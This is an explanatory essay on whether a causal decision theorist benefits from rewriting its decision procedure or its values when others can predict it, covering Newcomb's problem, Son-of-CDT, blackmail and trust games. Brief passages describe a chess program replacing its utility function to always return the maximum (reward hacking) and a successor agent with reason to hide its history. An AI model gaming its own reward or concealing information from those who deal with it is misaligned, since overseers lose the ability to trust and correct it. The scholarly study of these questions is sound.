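# Whether a causal decision theorist gains by changing its decision procedure or its values when others can predict its type

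## Self-modification, predictors and what counts as a gain

Causal decision theory (CDT), now the standard theory of rational choice in academic philosophy, is the rule that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. A person or machine that follows CDT can still do badly among others who can predict its choices. For example, lenders turn away a borrower they expect to default, and a blackmailer picks a victim he expects to pay. If such an agent could rewrite itself before meeting these people, it might conclude by CDT's own standard that it should become a different kind of agent, since rewriting itself is an act with effects like any other.

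Writers have proposed that the agent could adopt a different decision procedure, acquire different values, or keep both and bind itself in advance to particular acts, so that it has nothing to decide when the time comes. They disagree about which of these changes would be a gain and about what a gain would prove.

### How a causal decision theorist chooses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who doesn't study because he reasons that the effort would be wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He forgets that studying makes passing more likely. CDT credits an act for this kind of causal influence, but not for being a sign of something good that it does nothing to produce.

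Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, separates what a choice causes from what it is only evidence for. An agent faces two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor with a very good record has already forecast the choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

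David Lewis's formulation of CDT, from 1981, gives the calculation. Let each K be a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. The expected utility of an act A is then

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × u(K and A),

summed over the hypotheses K. P(K) stays the same whichever act is under consideration, and this is what makes the theory causal. Newcomb's problem has two hypotheses, one with the million in the box and one without. Write p for the agent's probability that the million is there, and count utility in dollars. Taking the opaque box alone is worth 1,000,000p. Taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. The second figure is larger by 1,000 for every value of p, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes, and usually leaves with $1,000.

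Evidential decision theory, the main rival, ranks acts by what one should expect on learning that one had performed them. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has been right in 99% of earlier cases, so someone who learns that he took one box should expect $990,000, and someone who learns that he took both should expect $11,000. A causal decision theorist can accept both numbers and still think them irrelevant, because the choice doesn't affect what is in the box.

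### Three more cases and their payoffs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect without communicating. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers an agent playing against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If p is the probability that the opponent cooperates, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so two copies that follow CDT both defect and get 1 each, when mutual cooperation would have given them 2 each. The opponent need not be an exact copy, because a machine is in much the same position when it faces programmers who know its inner workings and can predict with fair accuracy whether it will cooperate.

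Economists have studied a related difficulty as a game of trust. *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust* (Güth, Kliemt and Peleg, 2000) sets out the basic version. The first mover, here the predictor, decides whether to trust the second mover, here the agent. Without trust, both get s. With trust, the second mover either repays, so that both get r, or exploits the first mover, taking 1 and leaving him 0, where 1 > r > s > 0. If r is two thirds, s is one third and every payoff is multiplied by three, each player gets 1 without trust and 2 if the second mover repays. If the second mover keeps the money, he gets 3 and the first mover gets 0. A selfish second mover who is trusted keeps the money because 3 is more than 2. A first mover who foresees this declines to trust because he would get 0 instead of 1.

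Blackmail has the same structure, with a threat in place of an offer. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a woman who has discovered a man's indiscretion and considers demanding hush money. If he refuses and exposes her, both suffer, so she has reason to make the demand only of someone who will pay. Suppose the victim gets 0 if no threat comes, -1 if he pays and -9 if he refuses. Under threat, a causal decision theorist pays. Soares and Fallenstein give an example with higher stakes, in which a researcher who has read a trading program's source code can deploy a virus that will cost the program at least $150 million unless it hands over $100 million. The virus would ruin the researcher too, so he deploys it only against a program he is quite sure will pay.

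| Case | What a causal decision theorist does | Its payoff when the other party foresees this | Payoff of an agent whom the other party correctly expects to do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy or a predictor who answers in kind | Defects | 1 | 2 |
| Trust game | Keeps the money | 1 | 2 |
| Blackmail | Pays | -1 | 0 |

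In Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent acts without seeing what the other party has done, but in the trust game and in blackmail it sees this before it acts. By then, the act it would have benefited from being expected to choose is clearly the worse option.

### Values, decision procedure and act

An agent's values are what its utility function ranks as better or worse. Its decision procedure is the rule, such as CDT, that turns its values and beliefs into acts. The agent's type is the set of facts about it that others might detect, including its values, procedure and acts. A reading is the event in which a predictor gets information about the agent's type, and the signal is the information it gets. A signal may be about the agent's values, its procedure, or only what it is disposed to do.

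An agent could become someone who refuses blackmail in three ways. Schwarz suggests changing its values. A man with enough pride would rather bring the blackmailer down with him than submit, so refusing is the better act for him under CDT. Another agent might keep its values and adopt functional decision theory (FDT), the rule that one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. A third might put its money beyond its own reach so that it can't pay. Law and custom provide devices of this last kind. Güth and colleagues point to promises and contracts, which people use to change their own later payoffs in advance. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) focused on tastes instead. He argued that being known to blush when one lies can be a great advantage where an exchange depends on trust. His model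 derives tastes from their usefulness in situations where people must commit to actions that will later look unattractive.

An agent's acts alone will often not reveal whether it has changed its decision procedure or its values. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives a construction that shows this precisely for an agent that cannot modify itself. For any policy, meaning a rule that assigns an act to each possible history, one can define a utility function that gives maximum utility when the latest act conforms to the policy and zero when it does not. An agent with that utility function and a conventional decision procedure will follow the policy exactly. A change of values can therefore produce the same acts as any change of procedure. A predictor who looks only at what an agent will do has no reason to treat the two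 changes differently, but one who inspects source code or motives might.

### Putting a value on a change

Everitt and colleagues treat self-modification as part of an ordinary act. At each step their agent chooses a pair, something to do in the world and the policy (or the utility function) that will govern it from the next step on. The same treatment works for an agent facing a predictor. Call a possible change m, and the agent that exists afterwards the successor. The value of m to the agent that is considering it is

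V(m) = Σ P(s if m) × u(treatment that s brings, successor's act),

summed over the signals s that the predictor might receive. P(s if m) is the probability of the signal given that the agent makes the change, in the causal sense: how likely the signal would be as an effect of the change. The function u is the agent's utility function at the time it decides, in other words its original values. Leaving oneself alone is one of the options, and m is a gain if V(m) exceeds the value of that option.

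Suppose the predictor in the trust game reads the agent accurately after any change and receives one of two signals, "will repay" or "will keep the money". The unmodified agent would keep the money, so the predictor receives "will keep the money" with probability 1 and does not trust the agent. The sum is 1 × 1 = 1. A successor built to repay produces "will repay" with probability 1. The predictor trusts it and it repays, so the sum is 1 × 2 = 2 and the change is worth 1.

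That gain of 1 is a benefit minus a smaller loss. The benefit is that the change leads the predictor to trust the agent instead of withholding trust. The loss is that the successor, once trusted, takes 2 where the original agent would have taken 3. If the predictor's decision did not respond to the change, only the loss would remain. With a fixed probability q of being trusted, the original agent expects 3q + (1 - q) and the repaying successor expects 2q + (1 - q), which is less by q.

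This calculation is consistent with CDT, even though the successor's act is irrational by CDT's standards when the time comes. MacDermott and colleagues draw graphs that show how both can be true. The decision and the rule behind it have separate nodes, and the prediction depends on the rule. CDT evaluates an act by setting the decision node directly, which cuts its link to the rule and leaves the prediction unchanged. Setting the rule instead also affects the prediction, provided that the predictor has not yet made it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of CDT can hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but irrational to take one box.

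The formula uses the agent's original values because otherwise an agent could count itself better off just by changing what it values. Everitt and colleagues imagine a program that is rewarded for winning at chess and discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum. If the program judges the future by the values it will have then, the replacement is its best option. They call such an agent hedonistic. If it judges by its present values, it predicts that a successor indifferent to chess will play badly, and it leaves the function alone. They also describe an ignorant agent, which uses its present values but assumes it will keep following its present policy. That agent is indifferent between one rewrite and another and may damage itself by accident. Only an agent that predicts what its successor will actually do, and judges the result by its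 present values, can be relied on to perform well by those values. An agent that acquires a conscience to win trust may come to enjoy repaying, but by this standard the enjoyment counts as a gain only if the agent already valued that kind of enjoyment.

Güth and colleagues similarly separate a player's preferences from the measure of his success. In their model, a trustworthy player has an extra term in his preferences that makes repaying the rational choice for him, but they measure his success in material payoffs, which exclude that term. This measure agrees with an agent's original values if the agent originally cared only about money, but the two can differ if it also cared about something else.

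It remains disputed what should be compared. Schwarz observes that, once a threat has been made, the person who pays does far better than the person who refuses. The refuser looks better only if one also counts how often each of them is threatened. Schwarz thinks it reasonable to count this, so long as it results from the agent's own dispositions, and likens the exercise to asking what rule an engineer should install in an agent that is to collect the most utility over its lifetime. The value formula also includes the frequency of threats, since it sums over every treatment the agent might meet, but it does not favour any particular successor. Schwarz imagines someone who punishes agents that follow FDT by letting them choose only between bad options and worse ones, and who gives agents that follow CDT excellent options. In that environment a causal decision theorist would lose by adopting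 FDT, because its new signal would lead to worse treatment.

### When nobody reads the agent

Take the predictor away and the case for self-modification collapses. The computer scientist Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives a proof. He represents an agent as a function π that takes the history h of everything it has done and observed and returns two things: an act a′, and the agent π′ that will do the choosing next. An agent that leaves itself alone returns itself. Two equations fix the values:

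v(π, h) = u(h) + γ × v(π′, ha′)

v(π, ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) × v(π, hao)

The first equation defines an agent's value after a history as the utility of that history plus γ times the value of what follows from its next act and next self. The second defines the value after an act as an average over the possible observations o, each weighted by its probability ρ given the history and the act. The ideal agent π* returns the act and next self with the highest combined value after every history.

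Hibbard's Proposition 8.1 is that π* will never choose to modify itself if the environment can access the agent only through its observations and actions, the agent has the resources to carry out the calculation, and it changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history a rival π′ with some act a′ were strictly better than π* with any act. Then π′ with a′ would be better than π* with a′. Both values are averages over the same observations with the same weights, so π′ must do better after at least one observation. But π* picks the best available pair of act and next self after every observation, so no rival can do better after any of them.

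Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier version of the proposition. Everitt and colleagues later removed the assumption about ties. They proved that if an agent correctly predicts what its successors will do and judges outcomes by its current utility function, it may rewrite itself, but only into something that acts equally well by that function in the situations that actually arise. They note that Hibbard showed only that an optimal agent can refrain from modifying itself, whereas their result covers every optimal agent of the kind they describe.

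If the assumption about resources is relaxed, an agent short of computing power could gain by rewriting itself to reach the same decisions faster, even with no predictor involved. The gains in the four cases all come from breaking the first assumption, and the trust game shows where the proof then fails. The original agent gets 3 after observing "trusted" and 1 after observing "not trusted", while the repaying successor gets 2 and 1. The successor does no better after either observation, as the proof requires, but the two agents no longer put the same weights on the observations. Because the predictor reads each agent, all of the original agent's weight is on "not trusted" and all of the successor's is on "trusted", so the successor gets 2 and the original gets 1. Everitt and colleagues rule this out by assuming that percepts do not depend on self-modifications. They describe the assumption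 as mainly technical, and as reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity, but for an agent among predictors it determines whether self-modification can bring a gain.

A predictor can learn a good deal from an agent's acts alone without breaking this condition. Suppose a lender consults only a record of past repayments. An unmodified borrower can build up that record by repaying for as long as the record is worth more to it than the cash, and then stop, so it gains nothing by rewriting itself. It may gain if the lender can also see something that its past acts don't settle, such as a blush or its source code.

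## The view that it would replace its decision procedure

Soares and Fallenstein argue that a causal decision theorist able to rewrite itself would stop following CDT. They use a game between an agent and an exact copy of it. Both run the same source code, so in the same situation they will make the same choice unless the code leaves it to chance. Soares and Fallenstein were responding to the objection that programmers need not work out a decision theory for an intelligent system, because the system has reason to find and repair the faults in its own decision-making. They agree that a CDT agent would repair many of its faults, but argue that one can work out beforehand where the repairs would stop, and that the resulting procedure would still be unsatisfactory.

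### The agent about to be copied

Suppose a CDT agent knows that someone will soon copy it and that it will then play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy, with the same payoffs as before. The agent can rewrite itself before it is copied.

If the agent does not modify itself, both players will follow CDT and defect, and the agent will get 1. If it first rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, the copy will have the same instruction, so both will cooperate and the agent will get 2. The rewrite causes the copy to cooperate, just as correcting a document before photocopying it corrects the photocopies. CDT counts such effects, so it recommends the rewrite.

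The agent is still pursuing its own payoff. It would get 3 if it defected while its copy cooperated, but this is impossible as long as neither player can tell which of them is the original, because the copy also receives any instruction the agent gives itself. If they could tell, an agent that cared only about the original's payoff would instruct itself to defect if it is the original and cooperate if it is the copy.

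Once the copying is over, a rewrite changes only one of the players, so CDT no longer recommends it, even though the agent's preferences are the same as before. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that preferences alone don't determine which act is best, even for an agent that maximises expected utility. The agent also needs a way to work out what would happen under each alternative. They call this method and the preferences together an "optimization target". A CDT agent works out its alternatives afresh at every moment, holding fixed whatever it can no longer influence, so its target changes while its preferences stay the same. On this view, the agent should change its decision procedure and has no reason to change its values.

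Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an article on an online reference site, gives an example of how the drift can cost an agent money. A CDT agent expecting Newcomb's problem pays an assistant $100 to threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the clear box. After the prediction, the agent unexpectedly gets a chance to send the assistant away for another $100. It pays, even if it believes that the predictor foresaw all this and left the opaque box empty. It then takes both boxes and ends up with $800, less than if it had made no preparations.

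A causal decision theorist can reply that the two payments are consistent, because only the first decision could influence the prediction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares and Fallenstein did this work, grants that the agent never changes its ranking of the outcomes. But he argues that CDT is reflectively inconsistent, meaning that an agent using it would rather have a different procedure. He allows that an agent would keep CDT if it valued following CDT for its own sake, above any payoff. An agent that cares only about the money has no such reason to keep it.

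### The successor that CDT recommends

The argument also applies outside the Prisoner's Dilemma. If an agent is about to face any situation in which CDT does badly, and rewriting itself can still affect how others treat it, CDT recommends that it stop using CDT for that situation. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that if the agent could adopt any procedure at time t, CDT would recommend a successor that always chooses whatever would have been best by causal reasoning done at t.

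Lewis's notation can express this. Let a policy π assign an act to every observation the agent might make. At time t the agent gives each policy the score

W(π) = Σ P(K) × u(K and π installed at t),

where the sum is over the causal hypotheses K and the probabilities are the ones the agent has at t. The successor finds the policy with the highest score, looks up the act which that policy assigns to what it now observes, and performs it. It never replaces the probabilities in the formula with later ones. The effects of installing a policy include its effects on anyone who reads the agent after t.

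The trading program threatened with a virus shows the difference this makes. If the program installs the policy of paying, the researcher foresees payment and deploys the virus, which costs the program $100 million. The program loses nothing if it installs the policy of refusing before the researcher reads it, because he then foresees refusal and doesn't deploy the virus. Refusing therefore has the higher score. If the virus appears anyway, an ordinary CDT agent would pay, since refusing would now cost it more. The successor would still refuse, because the best policy at t assigns refusal to this observation.

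Soares and Fallenstein admit that it may seem strange for an agent to decline to take its own observation into account. They suggest that the agent acts as if it can't tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the researcher's forecast of what it would do if it saw one. They also argue more generally that an agent that chooses among policies can still respond to each observation on its merits when that is the best policy, whereas an agent that always responds that way can't adopt any other policy. So, by its own reckoning at t, the agent loses nothing by choosing a policy.

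### Son-of-CDT and the 7am line

Supporters of logical decision theories, a family that includes FDT, call the successor "Son-of-CDT". Arbital explains it with an agent that starts out following CDT and gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am. The agent wants its successor to follow logical decision theory about correlations formed after 7am and CDT about those formed before. The successor would therefore take one box in any Newcomb's problem where the predictor learns about the agent after 7am, and both boxes where the predictor learned about it earlier. It would also cooperate with a selfish clone made after 7am and defect against one made before.

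| Situation | Unmodified CDT | Son-of-CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, agent scanned at 8am | Takes both boxes | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| Newcomb's problem, agent scanned at 6am | Takes both boxes | Takes both boxes | Takes one box |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a clone made after 7am | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a clone made before 7am | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |

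The predictor can be just as well informed in the second case as in the first. From a scan at 6am, it can foresee how the agent will rewrite itself at 7am. But the agent choosing at 7am can't affect a scan that has already happened, so by CDT's standard it can't affect a prediction based on that scan either. If it installed FDT, its successor would leave $1,000 behind in every such case without changing what was in the opaque box. FDT therefore scores lower than Son-of-CDT by $1,000 times the probability of meeting this kind of problem. If the agent is certain that nobody has read or cloned it, and that nothing else is already correlated with its choices, the difference disappears, at least when predictors respond only to what the agent does.

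A participant in an online discussion of the successor challenged this reasoning with the example of a CDT agent whose only goal is that there should be more paperclips. He argued that it ought to hand control to an agent that followed logical decision theory throughout, because that agent would collect more money in problems set up before 7am and could use it to make more paperclips. Another participant replied that this holds only if the handover causes the extra money to be there. The first conceded that he had been assuming that the predictor would revise its prediction when the new agent took over. CDT does recommend the handover in that case, because it has an ordinary causal effect on the money, but not if the predictor has already filled the boxes.

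Causal order matters more than the hour. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the successor acts as if it controls things logically correlated with its choices only if they are causally downstream of its creation. It therefore does not act as if it controls a prediction made at 9am from a 6am backup, or the choice of a distant agent that happens to run the same program but has never had any causal contact with it. FDT treats the distant agent's choice as settled together with its own and cooperates, while Son-of-CDT defects.

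### Why the successor would not change again

A CDT agent that could first rewrite itself at noon would install a successor that evaluates policies as of noon. A successor installed at 7am has no reason to make the same change when noon comes, or to go on rewriting itself indefinitely, because it still asks which policy would have been best to install at 7am. That policy could have included a change at noon. If π is the policy the original agent installed, "follow π until noon and π′ from then on" is another policy with its own score, and the original agent would have installed it if it had scored higher than π.

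The same reasoning covers any agents that the successor builds. Arbital notes that they will all care whether a predictor's knowledge of them came from before or after the CDT agent first wrote the code. A real agent can't score every policy, so at noon it might discover one that would have scored higher at 7am. It would then have reason to switch, but it would be correcting a mistake by the standard it already had.

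This stability preserves an accident of timing. Two CDT agents might be alike except that one gained the power to rewrite itself at 6am and the other at 7am. Their successors, and all the agents those successors built, would permanently disagree about how to respond to a predictor who scanned them at 6.30. A causal decision theorist can defend the cutoffs by saying that neither agent could influence how others saw it before it had the power to change. That explains why each agent would choose its own cutoff, but it gives neither a reason to think that the other's successor has the wrong rule.

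Stability is also a weak reason to favor a rule. Arbital points out that an agent that always chose the first option in alphabetical order would choose to keep that rule, since "Alphabetical Decision Theory" comes before both "Causal Decision Theory" and "Logical Decision Theory".

### A new theory or a list of exceptions

In the copying example, the agent could secure its gain by following CDT except when dealing with its copy, with which it would cooperate. Yudkowsky considers a similar patch, a procedure identical to CDT except that it takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. An agent that installs this patch before being read by the predictor gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, and no new general theory would get it more. Examples like these show that CDT would recommend amending itself, but they don't settle whether it would recommend a change as large as adopting a different theory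 of choice.

Yudkowsky argues for a general rule because an agent that can't tell which problems are coming can't write an exception for each. It can still resolve to make the sort of decision that leads to the best results in any problem where its treatment depends on what sort of decision it makes. Arbital likewise describes an agent that chooses its successor without knowing which problems it will face. This uncertainty is a good reason for a general rule if the agent expects to meet many different predictors, but an agent that expects only a blackmailer and a lender would gain as much from two exceptions. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had never seen a formal framework for comparing the expected utility of abstract procedures, and that one could demonstrate CDT's preference for a different procedure only on specific problems.

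Even the general rule departs less from CDT than "replace" suggests. Soares and Fallenstein's successor still judges policies by their causal effects, and they describe the kind of procedure that would stop the drift as a variant of CDT that chooses policies instead of single acts. This gives it a practical advantage over FDT. Applying FDT in general requires working out what would follow if an algorithm had a different output from its actual one, and Soares and Fallenstein admit, as does Arbital, that nobody has a complete account of how to do this. The successor doesn't need such an account because it only has to work out what would have happened if the agent had installed different code at 7am, and installing code that other people later read is an ordinary cause.

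The rule that CDT recommends need not resemble a logical decision theory. Arbital describes a predictor, Upsilon, who puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only for an agent that decides between "one-boxing" and "two-boxing" by alphabetical order. Suppose Upsilon will read the agent after 7am. If the agent keeps CDT or adopts FDT, the opaque box will be empty and the agent will get $1,000. If it adopts the alphabetical rule, it will choose "one-boxing", which comes first, and get $1,000,000. CDT therefore recommends the alphabetical rule, at least for this choice. In a world full of such predictors, CDT would recommend the rule for every choice where they rewarded it.

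Yudkowsky accepts this. In his own example, a superintelligence will kill an agent's daughter unless the agent chooses between two boxes alphabetically, and an agent with access to its own source code saves her by adding an exception for one hour on one date. He replies that this is an unfair test of a decision theory, because the superintelligence responds to how the agent decides, while Newcomb's predictor responds only to what it decides. This distinction matters to whether such cases show that CDT is defective, but it doesn't affect what a CDT agent would install, because the agent has no reason to turn down an unfair gain. The formula "logical decision theory after 7am, CDT before" therefore describes the successor of an agent that expects others to respond only to its acts.

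### Whether the successor is well defined

The central question in an online exchange between Yudkowsky and a critic was how definite the successor is. They discussed the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A CDT proposer who knows that the responder will refuse anything less than $9.99 offers $9.99, since a cent is better than nothing. Yudkowsky claimed that a responder who follows logical decision theory could also refuse anything less from the CDT agent's successors. The CDT agent would believe that its choice of successor couldn't influence the responder's refusal, so it would build a successor that made the same offer.

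The critic doubted that the responder could say who counted as a successor. If the term covered every agent created after the first CDT agent, the responder would have to make the same demand of everyone, since some human beings already follow CDT. In a longer statement of the objection, he considered limiting the term to agents that a CDT agent had created on purpose. The responder would then also have to include whatever those agents created on purpose, and so on, or the original agent could escape by building an intermediary. But then any machine whose designers had once followed CDT would be a target. Another participant added that the responder would need to know the successor's history, which the successor would have a strong reason to hide.

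Yudkowsky answered that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm, that CDT agents should tend to converge on it, and that it is as well defined as CDT. The critic replied that Son-of-CDT could be anything, depending on what adversaries the agent expected to meet. If the responder treated some kind of agent fairly, the CDT agent would build an agent of that kind.

Each of them is right about something different. Soares and Fallenstein's recommendation is definite in that a time, a set of beliefs and a range of possible policies together determine which policies score highest. The content of those policies varies with the beliefs, as Upsilon's case shows. But the recommendation is only as precise as CDT, which Soares and Fallenstein consider underspecified. CDT requires a causal model in which the agent's act is a single point, and they think it is unclear how to draw such a model for an agent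 made of many parts, particularly if it runs on several machines at once.

Yudkowsky's claim about the ultimatum game requires both a definite recommendation and that every successor share one weakness, whatever its maker believed. Whether successors share it depends on what the responder is reacting to. If the responder examines the successor and would accept an even split from one that never offers more, the CDT agent can cause it to accept by building such a successor. If the responder chose its demand based on what it already knew about the original agent, nothing the agent builds can change that demand, and a successor that gives in will score higher than one that holds out.

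## The view that it should change its values and keep its procedure

In 2018 Schwarz proposed changing an agent's preferences and keeping its decision procedure, whereas Soares and Fallenstein's agent does the reverse. He accepts that people who make supposedly irrational choices seem to have an advantage in blackmail and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and that similar situations have probably come up often in human evolution. But he thinks evolution could have favoured different desires rather than irrational choices. A prisoner who cares as much about her clone's sentence as about her own can follow CDT and still have good reason to stay silent, just as the proud victim has good reason to refuse a blackmailer.

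Schwarz says that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. He grants that purely selfish agents in such a world might do better over their lifetimes by following FDT. His proposal is therefore meant for someone who can choose an agent's values as well as its procedure, such as an agent that can rewrite itself.

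Critics have replied that this avoids the question, because a decision problem specifies what the agent wants. A chess program doesn't get any better by counting the opening position as a win. The reply is fair if the question is what a selfish prisoner should do, but it is weaker if the agent is deciding what to become, because that agent still judges the result by its original values. By those values, the prisoner gains from coming to care about her clone, since she serves one year instead of five, while the chess program would still lose games.

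### Emotions as commitments

Schwarz was drawing on an older idea from Robert Frank. Frank's 1987 model of commitment produced tastes very different from those in conventional economic theory, and his book *Passions Within Reason* (1988) extended the argument to the emotions. According to the summary in Collins (2012), *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, guilt can restrain a person from cheating when a dispassionate calculation favours it, and anger can make him punish a cheat when the same calculation shows that punishing would do him more harm than good. Guilt is useful to the second mover in the trust game, and anger to the victim of blackmail.

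An article in Prospect explains the theory by separating immediate self-interest from ultimate reward. Frank's book opens with a massacre in the feud between the Hatfields and the McCoys, two American families. The killers gained nothing from the killing itself, but people who expect revenge may hesitate to attack.

Skyrms (2008), in *Commitment*, illustrates the difficulty with the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which will destroy all human life if an enemy attacks. The machine also goes off if anyone tampers with it, because its builders would want to switch it off after an attack. A government that truly wanted revenge would need no such safeguard. Changing one's values therefore has the advantage that the successor wants to do what it is disposed to do. But neither the machine nor the desire for revenge deters anyone who doesn't know about it, which is why Frank's cooperators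 need a visible sign, such as a blush.

For a fuller account, Schwarz recommends a chapter of Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* (1998), a book that draws on game theory to explain guilt, shame and other moral emotions. He also recommends Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), whose later edition (2014) includes a chapter called "Fairness and commitment". Skyrms's book asks how social behaviour might have evolved. The philosopher Philip Kitcher points out in "Games Social Animals Play" (1999) that its models might explain why people came to demand equal shares, but not why they resent someone who demands more. Because a propensity to behave in a certain way is different from an attitude towards that behaviour, even if evolution favoured cooperation, this alone doesn't show that it worked by changing people's values. Schwarz needs the further premise that feelings such as guilt and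 pride produce the behaviour. This is plausible for human beings, but that link would have to be built into a machine.

### How strong the new values must be

Suppose the agent comes to value an outcome at its own payoff plus w times the other player's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used so far, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. If the other player cooperates, the agent gets 2 instead of 3 by cooperating, and the other player gets 2 instead of 0. If the other player defects, the agent gets 0 instead of 1 by cooperating, and the other player gets 3 instead of 1. Cooperating is therefore the dominant choice if 2w is more than 1, which means any w above 1/2.

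Repaying in the trust game also costs the agent 1 and gives the other player 2, so the threshold is again 1/2. In Güth and colleagues' general notation, repaying is worth r + wr and keeping the money is worth 1, so the agent prefers to repay only if w is greater than (1 - r)/r.

With other payoffs, the agent may need to care more about the other player. In Schwarz's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a prisoner and her clone each serve five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten years. A prisoner who gives both sentences equal weight tries to minimize the total. If her clone stays silent, the total is 2 years if she does the same and 10 if she confesses. If her clone confesses, the total is 10 either way. Staying silent is therefore never worse for her, and it is better if there is any chance that the clone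 will stay silent. A prisoner who gives her clone's sentence half the weight of her own will stay silent only if she thinks the probability of the clone staying silent is above 5/12. Two such prisoners will both confess if each expects the other to confess.

Suppose a blackmail victim is proud and places a value of b on refusing to submit. Refusing is worth -9 + b to him and paying is worth -1, so he refuses if b is greater than 8. A desire for revenge could have the same effect. Suppose the hush money is worth 1 to the blackmailer and she loses 4 if she exposes him. If the victim values each unit she loses at v, refusing is worth -9 + 4v to him and paying is worth -1 - v, so he refuses if v is greater than 1.6.

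Concern for others makes blackmail harder to resist. If the victim gives the blackmailer's payoff a weight of 0.6, which is enough for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, his pride must be worth more than 11 for him to refuse, because refusing hurts someone he cares about. General benevolence therefore won't secure all the gains, because the agent would have to care about those who might trust it and be hard on those who threaten it.

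Newcomb's problem is different because taking the extra $1,000 hurts nobody, and a generous agent could use the money to help someone. Schwarz says his caring agent would take both boxes, even if both were transparent. The agent would take one box only if it had a taste for doing so. Suppose the taste is worth t dollars to the agent, and p is its probability that the $1,000,000 is there. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000p + t and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so t must be more than 1,000.

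| Case | What the agent comes to value | How much | Gain by its original values if the other party reads the change accurately before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy or a predictor who answers in kind | The other player's payoff | Weight above 1/2 | 1 |
| Trust game | The other player's payoff | Weight above 1/2 | 1 |
| Blackmail | Refusing to submit | More than 8 | 1 |
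| Newcomb's problem | Taking only one box | More than $1,000 | $999,000 |

Schwarz doesn't propose the taste for one box, because he thinks Newcomb's problem practically never arises in a world like ours. The taste also looks arbitrary compared with kindness and pride. But an agent that knew it was about to meet Newcomb's predictor would have the same kind of reason for acquiring the taste as an agent expecting a blackmailer has for acquiring pride.

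### New values or a new procedure under another name

The preference for taking one box raises a doubt about the whole proposal, because CDT puts no limit on what an agent may value. Lewis's formula assigns utility to a causal hypothesis together with an act, so an agent may care about the act itself. Everitt and colleagues' construction then gives a utility function for any behaviour, including an FDT agent's. If every new procedure is also CDT with suitable values, it is unclear what Schwarz and the supporters of FDT disagree about.

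The difference does largely disappear for an agent that judges by its original values. Everitt and colleagues treat a change of utility function as a special case of a change of policy for such an agent, because the new function matters only through what it leads the successor to do. A victim who refuses out of pride and one who refuses because he follows FDT both lose 9 by their original values if the blackmailer goes ahead. Schwarz judges the two refusals differently because he asks whether each man chooses rationally once threatened. The proud man gets what he now wants most. The follower of FDT suffers a loss he could have avoided and gets nothing he wants in return, and Schwarz calls FDT's advice in this case "insane".

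The two kinds of change also lead to different acts when the details of a problem vary. Suppose an agent follows CDT and places a value of $1,500 on taking only one box, and any predictor reads the agent after the change.

| Version of Newcomb's problem | CDT, caring only about money | CDT with the $1,500 taste | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable predictor, $1,000 in the clear box | Both boxes | One box | One box |
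| Reliable predictor, $2,000 in the clear box | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Coin toss instead of a predictor, $1,000 in the clear box | Both boxes | One box | Both boxes |

The taste has a fixed strength, so a large enough sum outweighs it, and it remains even when no predictor rewards it. An agent that follows FDT instead responds to how strongly its choice is correlated with the contents of the box. One could write a utility function that matched FDT in every row, but only by first working out what FDT recommends and then rewarding that act, so FDT would still determine the choice.

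We can also tell the two apart by how the successor feels about outcomes it didn't choose. Suppose it repays in the trust game, and a bank error then returns the money to it at the first mover's expense. A successor that cares about the first mover is sorry, while one that is still selfish and repaid only because its procedure required it is pleased.

The economist Amartya Sen drew a similar distinction. *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* reviews his view that commitment is an attitude distinct from sympathy and casts doubt on attempts to represent economic behaviour as utility maximisation. A person with sympathy repays because the other's loss would make him worse off too, while a person with commitment may repay even though he would be better off keeping the money. Schwarz's caring prisoner has sympathy, whereas Sen's commitment is closer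 to a new decision procedure.

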